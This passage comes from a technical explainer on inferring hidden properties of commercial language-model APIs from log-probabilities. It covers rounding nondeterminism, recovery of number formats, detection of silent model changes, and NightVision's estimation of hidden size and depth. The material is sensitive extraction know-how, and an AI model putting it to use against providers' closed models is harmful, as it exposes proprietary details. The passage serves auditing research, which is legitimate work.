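The smallest changes match each format's step size for values between 8 and 16. In both 16-bit formats, about half the gaps didn't change and 99.9% changed by at most six steps. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, probably because the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three. The researchers therefore describe the changes as "a small set of arithmetic paths" rather than random noise. A small set of paths produces a small set of log-probabilities, which is what customers saw from OpenAI's models.

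The number of paths depends on details unrelated to the model's design. With texts of 512 tokens, the small Qwen model gave the same gaps at every batch size tested. With texts of 320 or 384 tokens, more than half the gaps changed in batches of 8 and 16, but none did in batches of 32. An equivalent operation on Apple hardware gave identical results throughout. Even with a dense model, a customer could find several clusters with one prompt and a single cluster with a longer one, so a cluster count that varies with the prompt isn't evidence of near-ties in a router.

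Fu and colleagues tested larger dense models: Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They ran them in BF16 on three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910, using one chip at a time. Each setting had ten test prompts and 50 runs. They stopped comparing runs once one produced a different token, so every probability they compared followed the same text.

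For the ten most likely tokens at each position, they measured the difference between each token's highest and lowest probability over the 50 runs. The difference was below 0.01% for about 90% of tokens and reached 5% for only about 1%. These figures understate the effect because most of the ten tokens have probabilities close to zero, which can hardly change. The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability level.

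The softmax accounts for the difference. If only two tokens have any real chance and the gap between their logits changes by a small amount Δ, the probability p of the first changes by roughly

p(1 − p)Δ

One BF16 step of 0.125 in a logit raises a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.12%. This is why the variation Fu and colleagues measured was concentrated in the middle of the range. It also means one model may look more stable than another just because its probabilities for the prompt are closer to 0% or 100%.

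The results were much the same for all four models and all four chips, and for versions of Gemma3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so the amount of variation reveals very little about the size of a dense model. The number format matters more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the top token's probability in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under different serving conditions. The standard deviation of that probability averaged 0.22 to 0.54 percentage points in BF16 and 0.03 to 0.08 in FP16, whose steps are eight times finer.

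The studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical change in the logit gap differed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. This may be because Fu's group repeated each test alongside randomly chosen exam questions. A larger batch contains more questions of different lengths, which gives the kernels more ways to vary over 50 runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared one fixed batch with a solo run.

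### When rounding changes the choice of experts

Rounding and experts could both help explain the clusters. In the earlier example of a near-tie, a router chose two experts, and its three highest scores were 5.1, 4.000 and 3.999. The softmax gives the two chosen experts weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so if rounding swaps the second expert for the third, a quarter of the layer's output comes from a different expert. Dense layers don't switch between experts, so their rounding errors tend to stay small.

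*MoE Pretraining* (2026) confirms that rounding changes router choices at near-ties. It compared training runs that differed only in rounding. The researchers paired router choices from early in training, one that had changed between runs and one that hadn't. The changed choice had the narrower margin in 97% to 100% of pairs.

Most measurements of how much these switches matter compare the program that serves a model with the one that trains it, so they probably overstate the effect a customer of a single service would see.

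*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* found that about 10% of router choices differed between the program that generates text and the one used for training, and tested the effect of making them match. The researchers recorded which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B used while generating text and forced the training program to use the same ones. This reduced the KL divergence between the programs' probabilities, which is zero when two distributions are identical, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. For a dense model, Qwen3-8B, the divergence was 0.00064, so different choices of expert accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the two models. Tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the programs also became ten times rarer. *Relax* (2026) used the same method on the same model and reported a smaller improvement, a drop of about 38% in the log-probability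 mismatch.

Yu and colleagues looked at individual log-probabilities instead. They compared Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with the dense Qwen1.5-14B and recorded which experts the MoE model used for each token.

| Model and routing | Standard deviation of the change | Changes above 0.5 | Changes above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.079 | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in every layer | 0.240 | 4.51% | 0.47% |
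| Mixture of experts, different experts in at least one layer | 0.343 | 10.35% | 1.62% |

On average the programs chose different experts in 3.69 of the model's 24 layers. The changes were three times as large as in the dense model even where all the current token's experts matched. This may be because the programs had used different experts for earlier tokens, whose vectors feed into later ones. The researchers couldn't check this because the routes matched for the whole preceding text in only 0.25% of cases. They conclude that routing greatly amplifies the differences but isn't the only source of them.

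So rounding on a busy server should make the probabilities from a mixture of experts vary in two ways, even when no expert is full. They should often shift by a few steps, and occasionally jump further when rounding sends a token to a different expert.

### Telling the explanations apart

Someone who controls the server could distinguish between the three explanations. The table shows what each predicts if it is the only cause.

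| Change to the server | Rounding in a dense model | Rounding that changes the experts | Experts that overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use batch-invariant kernels | Variation stops | Variation stops | Variation continues |
| Remove the limit on each expert | No effect | No effect | Variation stops |
| Force the same experts every time | Not applicable | Large jumps stop, small changes remain | Variation stops |
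| Calculate in FP32 | Variation nearly disappears | Changes of expert become much rarer | Variation continues |

Even with a fixed batch size, changing the content of the other requests to a mixture of experts can change the answer through rounding as well as overflow. Each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. If the other requests change from poetry to code, an expert may receive 40 tokens instead of 25, and its kernel may add numbers in a different order. In a dense model, fixing the number and length of the other requests should fix the order of addition, whatever those requests contain. To isolate overflow in a mixture of experts, the experimenter also has to use batch-invariant kernels.

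An outsider can't make any of the changes in the table to a closed model. They can send requests at busy and quiet times, but the results would vary with load under all three explanations. Sending a burst of extra requests doesn't help much either, because the outsider can't tell which of them share a batch.

Some commercial services return log-probabilities for open dense models, so an outsider can measure how much a dense model's log-probabilities vary under real traffic and use the result as a partial control. But the services' hardware and software will differ from OpenAI's, and both affect rounding.

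GPT-4o looks much more like a mixture of experts than a dense model in the size of its log-odds jumps. In AI Singapore's 10,000 GPT-4o replies, the log-odds of "Heads" were usually 3.25, but they differed from that by more than 1 in about a quarter of the replies. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the log-odds of the generated token moved by more than 1 for 0.028% of tokens in the dense model and 1.13% in the mixture of experts.

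The evidence is weaker when the changes are counted in rounding steps. GPT-4o's log-odds moved in steps of 0.25, which is the BF16 spacing for values between 32 and 64 and four times the step in the small Qwen model. The furthest clusters were six steps below the usual value and five above it, and 99.9% of the small dense model's changes were also within six steps. If rounding errors grow in proportion to the spacing, a dense model with logits between 32 and 64 could produce GPT-4o's whole range. It isn't clear that they do, because Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, within one model, errors at positions with the largest top logits were only 1.23 times as large as errors at positions with the smallest.

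The high share of large jumps is weaker evidence for the mixture-of-experts explanation than it seems, because AI Singapore used a single prompt. If one order of addition produces an unusually large change for that prompt, the change will recur whenever the server uses that order. The coin-flip data therefore favour the mixture-of-experts explanation slightly, and only because of the size of the jumps. Sending several hundred different prompts a few dozen times each would give a distribution of jump sizes to compare with those of dense models. At the price AI Singapore paid, collecting this data from GPT-4o would have cost an outsider a few dollars.

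## 2025–2026: Reading number formats and detecting model changes

Nobody has established what causes the clusters in repeated log-probabilities, but some uses of the data don't require an explanation. An outsider can work out the number format of a model's logits and tell when a provider has changed what it serves. Both are narrower than a claim about how many experts a model has, and researchers have tested both on open models where they knew the right answer.

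### Recovering the number format

Log-probabilities usually arrive as 32-bit numbers (FP32), even when the model produced its logits in a coarser format such as BF16. FP32 has 16 more fraction bits than BF16, so a BF16 logit stored as FP32 ends in 16 zeros. The serving software then subtracts the shared constant, which it calculates in FP32, and this overwrites the zeros. Zhang and colleagues look for a constant that restores the zeros when added to every log-probability from the same request.

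Trying all 4.3 billion FP32 values as the constant would take hours. The researchers start from the first logit instead, because if it is a BF16 number it has only 65,536 possible values:

1. Guess one of these values for the first logit.
2. Subtract the first log-probability from the guess to get the constant it implies.
3. Add this constant to the next log-probability. If the result isn't a BF16 number, discard the guess. Otherwise go on to the next one.
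4. If any guess survives all 20 log-probabilities, the logits fit BF16.

This takes milliseconds. The researchers repeat it for each format, from coarsest to finest, and stop at the first that fits. They try two versions of FP8, then BF16, then FP16, and if none fits, they report FP32. The order matters because logits that fit a coarse format nearly always fit the finer ones too.

Their worked example has five tokens. Guessing 2.125 for the first logit implies a constant of 3.137399435.

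| Token | Log-probability | After adding the constant |
|---|---|---|
| new line | −1.012399435 | 2.125 |
| I | −2.371774435 | 0.765625 |
| space | −2.828805685 | 0.30859375 |
| You | −3.793649435 | −0.65625 |
| It | −4.059274673 | −0.921875238 |

The first four results are BF16 numbers. The fifth differs from the BF16 number −0.921875 by about 0.0000002 because FP32 subtraction also rounds. The researchers therefore accept any result within 0.00001 of a number the format can represent.

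If the first logit were 6, the second would be 4.640625. BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart, and 4.640625 is halfway between two of them, so the first logit can't be 6. But it could be 2.140625, the next BF16 number after 2.125. This raises every logit by 0.015625, and all five are still BF16 numbers. The five log-probabilities therefore establish the format but not the constant that sets the absolute level of the logits.

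A finer format is very unlikely to be mistaken for a much coarser one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being an FP8 number, so the chance that all 20 numbers would be FP8 numbers is around 1 in 10³⁰.

### Tests and results

The researchers tested the method on GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model with FP32 logits. They rounded the logits to each format themselves, computed the log-probabilities and ran the search on 100 prompts. The method's main weakness was distinguishing the two versions of FP8. It misidentified E4M3, which has three fraction bits, as E5M2, which has two, on 11% of prompts.

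In one of these cases the true logits were 1.625, 0.625, 0.625, −0.75 and −1. Adding 1.375 to each gives 3, 2, 2, 0.625 and 0.375, all of which E5M2 can represent. Both sets of logits produce the same log-probabilities, so no analysis of that list alone could determine which set is correct. More prompts usually resolve the ambiguity, because E4M3 logits eventually form a list that no shift can fit to E5M2.

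Zhang and colleagues then sent each of ten closed models 100 simple prompts, such as "What is A + B?" with numbers in place of A and B.

| Format of the logits | Models | Prompts that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1-nano | 98% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |

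The other 3% of GPT-4o prompts gave a result of FP8. The researchers attribute this to very large logits, where neighboring BF16 numbers are so far apart that they can fit an FP8 pattern by chance.

They had no way to check these results, whereas OpenAI had confirmed the hidden dimensions that Carlini's group found. The BF16 results are still convincing, because it is hard to see what else would put 20 values on such a coarse grid. The evenly spaced steps in AI Singapore's coin-flip data also point to BF16.

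The FP32 results are weaker, since the method reports FP32 when no other format fits. It would also report FP32 for a provider that uses an unusual format, or one whose software scales or penalizes BF16 logits in FP32 before the softmax. The test on GPT-Neo couldn't reveal this problem, because the researchers rounded the logits immediately before the softmax.

Even a correct result identifies only the number format of the logits. A provider can store the weights in 4 bits and still calculate the logits in BF16. The method also can't distinguish FP16 from TF32, an Nvidia format with the same number of fraction bits. It needs several log-probabilities from the same position, but Cohere, for example, returns only the one for the chosen token.

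A provider can defeat the published method by adding random noise to each log-probability. Noise of 0.001 changes a probability by only 0.1% of its value but is 100 times the method's tolerance. But an outsider could raise the tolerance, and noise that small wouldn't hide a grid with steps of 0.125.

The work appeared in the blog post track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its authors thought publishing was low-risk, partly because a model's number format is little use to an attacker.

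### Tracking average log-probabilities

A change in number format can reveal that a provider has altered its service, but most alterations don't affect the format. In 2025, for example, xAI's Grok on X ran on three occasions with a modified system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's message. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

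To detect such changes, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a one-letter prompt, "x", and request a single token with its top-token list. They average each token's log-probability over many replies and compare the averages from two periods, because identical requests can return different values even when nothing has changed.

If a token is missing from one reply's list, they fill the gap with the lowest log-probability in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average change per token,

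S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where m is the number of tokens seen in either period, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log-probabilities in the two periods.

Suppose a provider retrains the three-token sky model, and the logit for "clear" falls from 1 to 0.8. The log-probability of "clear" falls by 0.155, and those of "blue" and "grey" each rise by 0.045 because the shared constant has changed. S is the average size of these three changes, 0.082.

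Whether 0.082 is a large difference depends on how much the replies vary even when the model stays the same. To find out, the researchers pool the replies from both periods, shuffle them, split them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate S. They repeat this many times. If only 1% of the shuffled splits give an S at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01.

This permutation test works even if the log-probabilities fall into clusters instead of following a bell curve, but it assumes that replies from the two periods are interchangeable when nothing has changed. If the analyst collects one set at a busy time and the other at night, different batch sizes could make an unchanged model fail the test. Chauvin and colleagues still count a lasting shift of this kind as a change, because their test is meant to detect new hardware and software as well as new weights.

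### How small a change it detects

The researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange, containing 58 altered versions of each of five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Some versions were trained a little further, and others had random noise added to their weights or a fraction of their weights removed. The researchers mixed the test prompts with other people's conversations to imitate how log-probabilities vary on a busy server.

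The table compares their method with two that use only text. MMLU-ALG checks whether the model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions has changed, and Model Equality Testing compares longer replies. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | Tokens per test (sent and received) | Cost per year |
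|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers used. The uncertainty ranges for the first two scores overlap, so the main advantage of log-probability tracking over MMLU-ALG is that it is cheaper. The difference in sensitivity is clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking reached a score of 0.9 when the researchers removed about one weight in a thousand, the smallest fraction they tried. To reach the same score, they had to remove one in 16 for MMLU-ALG and half for Model Equality Testing.

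The smallest training change the method detected was one step on a single conversation. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of training that needs fewer resources because it adjusts the weights through a pair of small matrices, but so were the other two methods. For one small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary training, so the number of steps isn't a good measure of how much a model has changed.

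The same researchers designed the benchmark and the winning method. They deliberately chose very small changes, so the low score for Model Equality Testing doesn't mean it misses larger ones.

### What they found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour, some for more than four months (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider). They compared each set of 24 replies with the next, so every set covered a full day, including busy and quiet hours. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

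Fireworks had nine changes on 14 endpoints. OpenAI had none on 19, although Microsoft's Azure had one on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models. A customer might expect these to be the most stable, since anyone can download the weights and see what the provider is supposed to be running.

The researchers had no list of real changes to check against, so they counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1 means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. This strict threshold made the live test far less sensitive than the benchmark, where the researchers could compare against models known to be unchanged. The count of zero for OpenAI means that they saw no large change on its endpoints, but they may have missed smaller ones.

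The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a specific case.

A provider could also avoid detection by recognising the one-letter prompt and always returning the same stored answer, or by refusing such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface. The minimum makes tracking more expensive, whatever OpenAI's reason for it.

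Even with better statistics, the method also can't detect a compressed version that a provider has served since the first day, because it only compares an endpoint with its own past.

### Comparing samples of text

Comparing a service's replies with those from a trusted copy of the model can show that the service was running the wrong model from the start. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from commercial services with replies from Meta's published Llama weights, which the researchers ran themselves. Their test needs no log-probabilities, so it also works on interfaces that return only text.

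In the standard version, they ask both models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, collecting about ten replies to each at temperature 1. They measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

(average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

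Suppose the reference replies are "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the service's replies are "a red fox" and "a red dog". Replies from the same source match in two positions. Across sources, two pairs match in two positions and two match in one, so the average is 1.5. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If both sources had the same distribution, the statistic would average zero over many samples.

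Counting matches position by position misses some differences between models. One model might answer "red fox" or "blue dog" equally often, and another "red dog" or "blue fox" equally often. Each word is equally common in its position for both models, so the expected statistic is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Measures that compare whole replies would detect this difference, but they usually need far more data because two long replies are seldom identical. Gao and colleagues found that counting matches by position worked best in practice.

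With ten replies per prompt, the test's median detection rate across altered models, including compressed and watermarked versions, was 77.4%. The rate varied widely between models. The test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, but it flagged an 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-positive rate. It also had trouble distinguishing FP16 from FP32.

They audited 31 endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024, for under $1 each. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the FP32 and FP16 versions of the model. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5-turbo was.

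Failing the test doesn't prove that a provider is running a different model. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference, and Gao and colleagues show in a separate experiment that their test easily detects a different temperature. A provider that ran the right weights but ignored the requested temperature could therefore also fail.

A pass is equally hard to interpret. Together had disclosed that it compressed models, yet all its endpoints passed. (Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together, but according to the paper, the company didn't see the work before publication.) *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 audit of unofficial services that claim to offer closed models, used the test to flag one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but cautions that passing doesn't certify that a service is faithful.

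### Using near-ties to detect changes from text

Longer replies at temperature 1 are expensive and mostly reflect the random choice of tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper text-only test that returns to temperature 0.

The researchers look for prompts where the top two tokens are tied, called border inputs. At temperature 0, most prompts always give the same first token, and a tiny change to the model won't alter it. On a border input, the first token varies between requests, and even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. The researchers prove that if the top tokens are tied, the signal from a small change grows without limit relative to the sampling noise as temperature approaches zero. If they aren't tied, that ratio shrinks to zero.

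The researchers attribute the many ties they found to rounding and variation between responses to identical requests. Most methods average this variation out or avoid it, as Zhang's group does by using a single request, but this test depends on it.

The researchers find border inputs by trial and error alone, sending thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeping those whose replies don't all start with the same token. In nine open models, between 0.5% and 6% of prompts qualified. The researchers then record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference. To check the model later, they collect three more replies to each input.

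If a prompt originally gave two tokens equally often, an unchanged model will still give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, it will do this on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

On an expanded version of TinyChange, the new test reached a detection score of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The new test was nearly as good as log-probability tracking.

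The researchers also ran it for 23 days on 53 live endpoints and found eight lasting changes. One matched a publicly recorded change on 29 January 2026, when Together redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. The match shows that the test can detect a real change on a commercial service, though replacing the whole model is about the easiest change to detect.

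A separate survey found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, so the method doesn't work everywhere. It may also stop working at temperature 0 if providers adopt batch-invariant kernels, because the same prompt would then always give the same token. A slightly higher temperature would restore the variation. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many services behave differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it, but he doesn't know why.

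### Working out what changed

None of these tests can identify the cause of a change. New weights, a new system prompt and new GPUs can all shift the same log-probabilities or break the same tie. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers alter their output through undocumented settings, such as repetition penalties. It therefore compares a service with a range of legitimate configurations instead of a single reference.

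Many real problems also affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues point out that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Averaging dilutes such faults. If 16% of requests reach a faulty server, the average log-probability shifts by only 16% of the shift on that server. For S to exceed the live threshold of 1, the faulty server's log-probabilities would have to shift by more than 6 on average. *API-TAIL* instead looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model under any normal settings.

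The choice of prompt can help narrow down the cause of a model change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model against its own 4-bit version. A prompt that allowed many different answers exposed the compressed version in 42% of queries, while a more predictable prompt did so in 6%, about the false-alarm rate. With the first prompt, about 72 queries would be enough to catch a provider that secretly sent a tenth of its requests to the compressed version.

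If the provider has switched to another model altogether, patterns in the new model's answers may identify it. Language models asked for a random number tend to give some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are differs from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses such one-word answers to identify a model's family.

Anyone already tracking log-probabilities can use the same data to check for a change of number format. Many services return 20 values per reply, all from the same position, which is what Zhang's method requires. If the logits went from BF16 to FP8 on the day the average log-probabilities shifted, compression would be the likely explanation. If the logits stayed in BF16, the provider could still have compressed the weights.

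## 2026: Estimating size when only one log-probability is returned

The 2024 rank method needed logit bias, and most later tests on log-probabilities need a list of top tokens. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues described NightVision, which estimates the hidden dimension using only the log-probability of each token the model outputs. It then uses response times to estimate the depth and the parameter count. Other researchers that year estimated parameter counts from text alone, by testing how much a model can recall.

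### What the interfaces return

NightVision's usefulness depends on what providers still expose. Zhang's group says that no frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic still returns log-probabilities, while Ellis's group assumes that models return one per token. OpenAI's documentation doesn't support either position.

Many of OpenAI's newer models can write hidden reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities only when this setting is "none", the default for both. Requesting log-probabilities at any other setting causes an error, and requesting them from the original GPT-5 or its mini and nano versions always does. The same rule applies to temperature. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort levels from "low" to "max", with no "none". *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, from the API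 vendor CometAPI, reports that OpenAI advises developers to remove temperature and top-token requests when they switch to Astra.

Customers' tests fill in some of the other models.

| OpenAI model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Several top tokens per position |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | None |
| GPT-5.1 | Returned in customers' tests |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning turned off |
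| GPT-6 Astra | None |

The first row comes from replies a customer posted in *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, which show four candidates at each position. The GPT-5.1 result comes from the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, where one customer found that replies include the top-token list only if the request includes a separate option.

Zhang's group is right about Astra but not about GPT-5.4. Ellis's group is right that OpenAI has cut back access, but OpenAI tends to return either a whole list of log-probabilities or none. Their description better fits Cohere, which returns only the chosen token's log-probability. For Google and Anthropic, Zhang's group makes the more specific statement, and Ellis's group tested no commercial model that would contradict it.

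OpenAI hasn't removed logit bias from all its models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a customer reports that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias and temperature but did not return log-probabilities. If the bias still affects which token the model picks, the text-only search by Carlini's group needs only those two settings.

NightVision could in principle run on GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, since the model then returns the chosen token's log-probability along with a list of top tokens. The list adds little, because it contains the same few tokens each time and the method needs thousands of different ones.

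### Collecting the same tokens for every prompt

Without logit bias, an outsider sees a token's log-probability only when the model chooses that token. The rank method needs a table with one row per prompt, one column per token and no gaps. NightVision fills the table by sending each prompt repeatedly until enough tokens have appeared under every prompt. These tokens are the common set.

The common set has to be larger than the hidden dimension. A table with 1,000 columns can't have a rank above 1,000, so a common set of 1,000 tokens would give the same estimate for a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 as for one with 4,096. As in the 2024 method, the outsider also needs somewhat more prompts than the hidden dimension.

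Ellis and colleagues use prompts of five random characters, drawn from sets such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols. Such strings probably never appeared in the model's training data, so it spreads its probability over many tokens. After an ordinary prompt such as "The capital of France is", it would output "Paris" nearly every time, and most of the vocabulary would never appear. A search program changes the random prompts one character at a time and keeps those whose most likely token has the lowest probability.

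Raising the temperature to 2 spreads the probability further. For one of the good prompts, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability at temperature 1 and 14% at temperature 2. For a poor prompt, they still held 34% at temperature 2, so a high temperature can't make up for a poor prompt.

It doesn't matter whether the interface also applies the temperature to the log-probabilities it returns, because halving every logit in the table doesn't change the table's rank.

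Even with perfectly flat distributions, the collection takes a huge number of requests. If all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely and the outsider draws N samples from each of D prompts, the expected size of the common set is

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴺ)ᴰ

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, it takes about 870,000 samples per prompt, or 17 billion requests in total, to find 4,096 tokens that have appeared under every prompt. By then, only about 16 tokens have yet to appear under any given prompt, but these differ between prompts, so 96% of the vocabulary is missing under at least one.

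Dropping the worst prompts reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose four prompts have produced the tokens marked below.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| 2 | seen | seen | seen | – |
| 3 | seen | seen | seen | – |
| 4 | seen | – | – | – |

Only token A appears under all four prompts. NightVision repeatedly deletes the row or column with the highest share of gaps. Here it deletes column D and then the row for prompt 4, leaving a full table of three prompts and three tokens. The researchers start with 20,000 prompts, far more than the hidden dimension of any model they tested, so they can delete many of them.

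### Finding the bend

With logit bias, Carlini's group saw the singular values fall sharply just after the hidden dimension. But those from the NightVision table decline smoothly, so dividing each value by the next one doesn't show where the real directions end.

Ellis and colleagues multiply the table by its own transpose and take the arctangent of each eigenvalue of the result. These eigenvalues are the squares of the table's singular values. Eigenvalues of 1,000 and 1,000,000 both become about 1.57, while an eigenvalue of 0.1 barely changes. The large values therefore form a plateau, and the hidden dimension should be near where the plateau ends.

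To find the edge, the program uses the curve's slope to locate the point where the curve falls most steeply and the point where it levels off again. It picks the sharpest downward bend between them and rounds up to a multiple of 128, since most developers choose hidden dimensions that are multiples of 128. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, the two points were at 3,585 and 4,730.

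The eigenvalue must also be no more than π at the first landmark and no more than π/2 at the second. These fixed limits suit the noise in the researchers' tables, but a commercial service may be noisier. GPT-4o's log-probabilities suggest that its logits are rounded in steps of 0.125. By the formula for the noise floor, such rounding could produce eigenvalues of up to about 31 in a table of 6,000 by 6,000, and the program would then be searching for the edge of the plateau within the noise.

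Nondeterminism is a bigger problem. Each row of the table may take nearly a million requests, and a live service would spread them across different servers and batches, which can shift the log-probabilities. An outsider could average the values returned for the same token, but rare tokens would appear only a few times. Ellis's group ran every model on its own hardware, mostly with one software library, so its results don't show how well the method works despite this variation.

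### How accurate it was

The researchers developed NightVision on seven open models and tested it on 32 others, with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The main result is a mean error of 23% in the estimated hidden dimension. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. The paper also gives several other averages, which cover different models and use estimates based on different information.

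| Estimate | Models | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | All 32 | 23% |
| Hidden dimension | Mixture-of-experts models | 9% |
| Hidden dimension | Larger models, from 4 billion (dense) to 30 billion (mixture of experts) | about 40% |
| Depth and parameter count, given the true hidden dimension | At least 3 billion parameters | about 53% |
| Depth, using the estimated hidden dimension | Same larger models | about 25% |
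| Parameter count, using the estimated hidden dimension | Same larger models | about 65% |

The 40% figure is more relevant to commercial models than the 23% figure, because small models lower the overall average: their smaller hidden dimensions require a smaller common set. No model in the test had a hidden dimension above 4,096, half that of LLaMA 65B, which Carlini's group had measured.

The worst estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 49% to 64%, all for dense models. Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, but even at the largest budget the two landmarks were at 1,655 and 3,077, so the estimate had to be too low. The researchers think they collected too few samples. An outsider studying a closed model would have trouble detecting this problem because the program returns a number either way. One precaution is to repeat the analysis with more samples and distrust any estimate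 that keeps rising.

Collecting enough samples for a useful estimate took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000. At OpenAI's prices for Astra, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it would cost about $4.4 million, if Astra returned the necessary data. Carlini's group paid at most $800 to find the hidden dimension of an OpenAI model. By Ellis and colleagues' own count, NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the most restricted version of the logit-bias attack.

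A request in these tests uses about 40 tokens. One is output, and most of the others are a system prompt. The median budget is therefore about 10 billion requests, which would take nearly four months at 1,000 per second and would be hard for a provider to miss. But if the provider charges once for a prompt and returns many completions, the outsider pays mainly for output, and the illustrative $400,000 falls to around $10,000. Price is therefore a weaker defence than it looks, and limiting the number of completions would probably protect a model better.

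### Why mixtures of experts did better

Ellis and colleagues suggest that their method works better on mixture-of-experts models because each token passes through only a few experts. They argue that the output then depends on fewer parameters and the table reaches its full rank sooner. They didn't test this hypothesis.

A simpler explanation is that the method struggles with large hidden dimensions, and none of the six mixture-of-experts models in the test has one. Their hidden dimensions are all between 1,024 and 2,048, while half of the other 26 models have hidden dimensions above 2,048. The average for the mixture-of-experts models would therefore be better even if routing made no difference.

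It also isn't obvious that routing should help. The table reaches full rank once the hidden vectors from different prompts point in enough independent directions, and using fewer weights per token doesn't make those vectors more varied. Sending different prompts to different experts might, but the researchers propose a different mechanism.

The paper's list of models includes Qwen3-1.7B, which is dense, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Both have a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 151,936, so if routing helps, the mixture of experts should need fewer samples. A few such pairs would be better evidence than the group averages.

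### Depth from response times

Rank says nothing about the number of layers, so the second stage of NightVision measures how long the model takes to read a prompt. In each layer, attention compares every token with the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a long prompt therefore roughly quadruples this work. Each comparison also takes longer if the vectors are longer, and every layer repeats the process. The researchers model the response time as

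T = βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the prompt's length in tokens and d the hidden dimension. The constant β depends on the hardware and software, and α is a fixed delay. They fit both constants using open models whose L and d they know. They then time the target model, insert the estimated d and solve for L.

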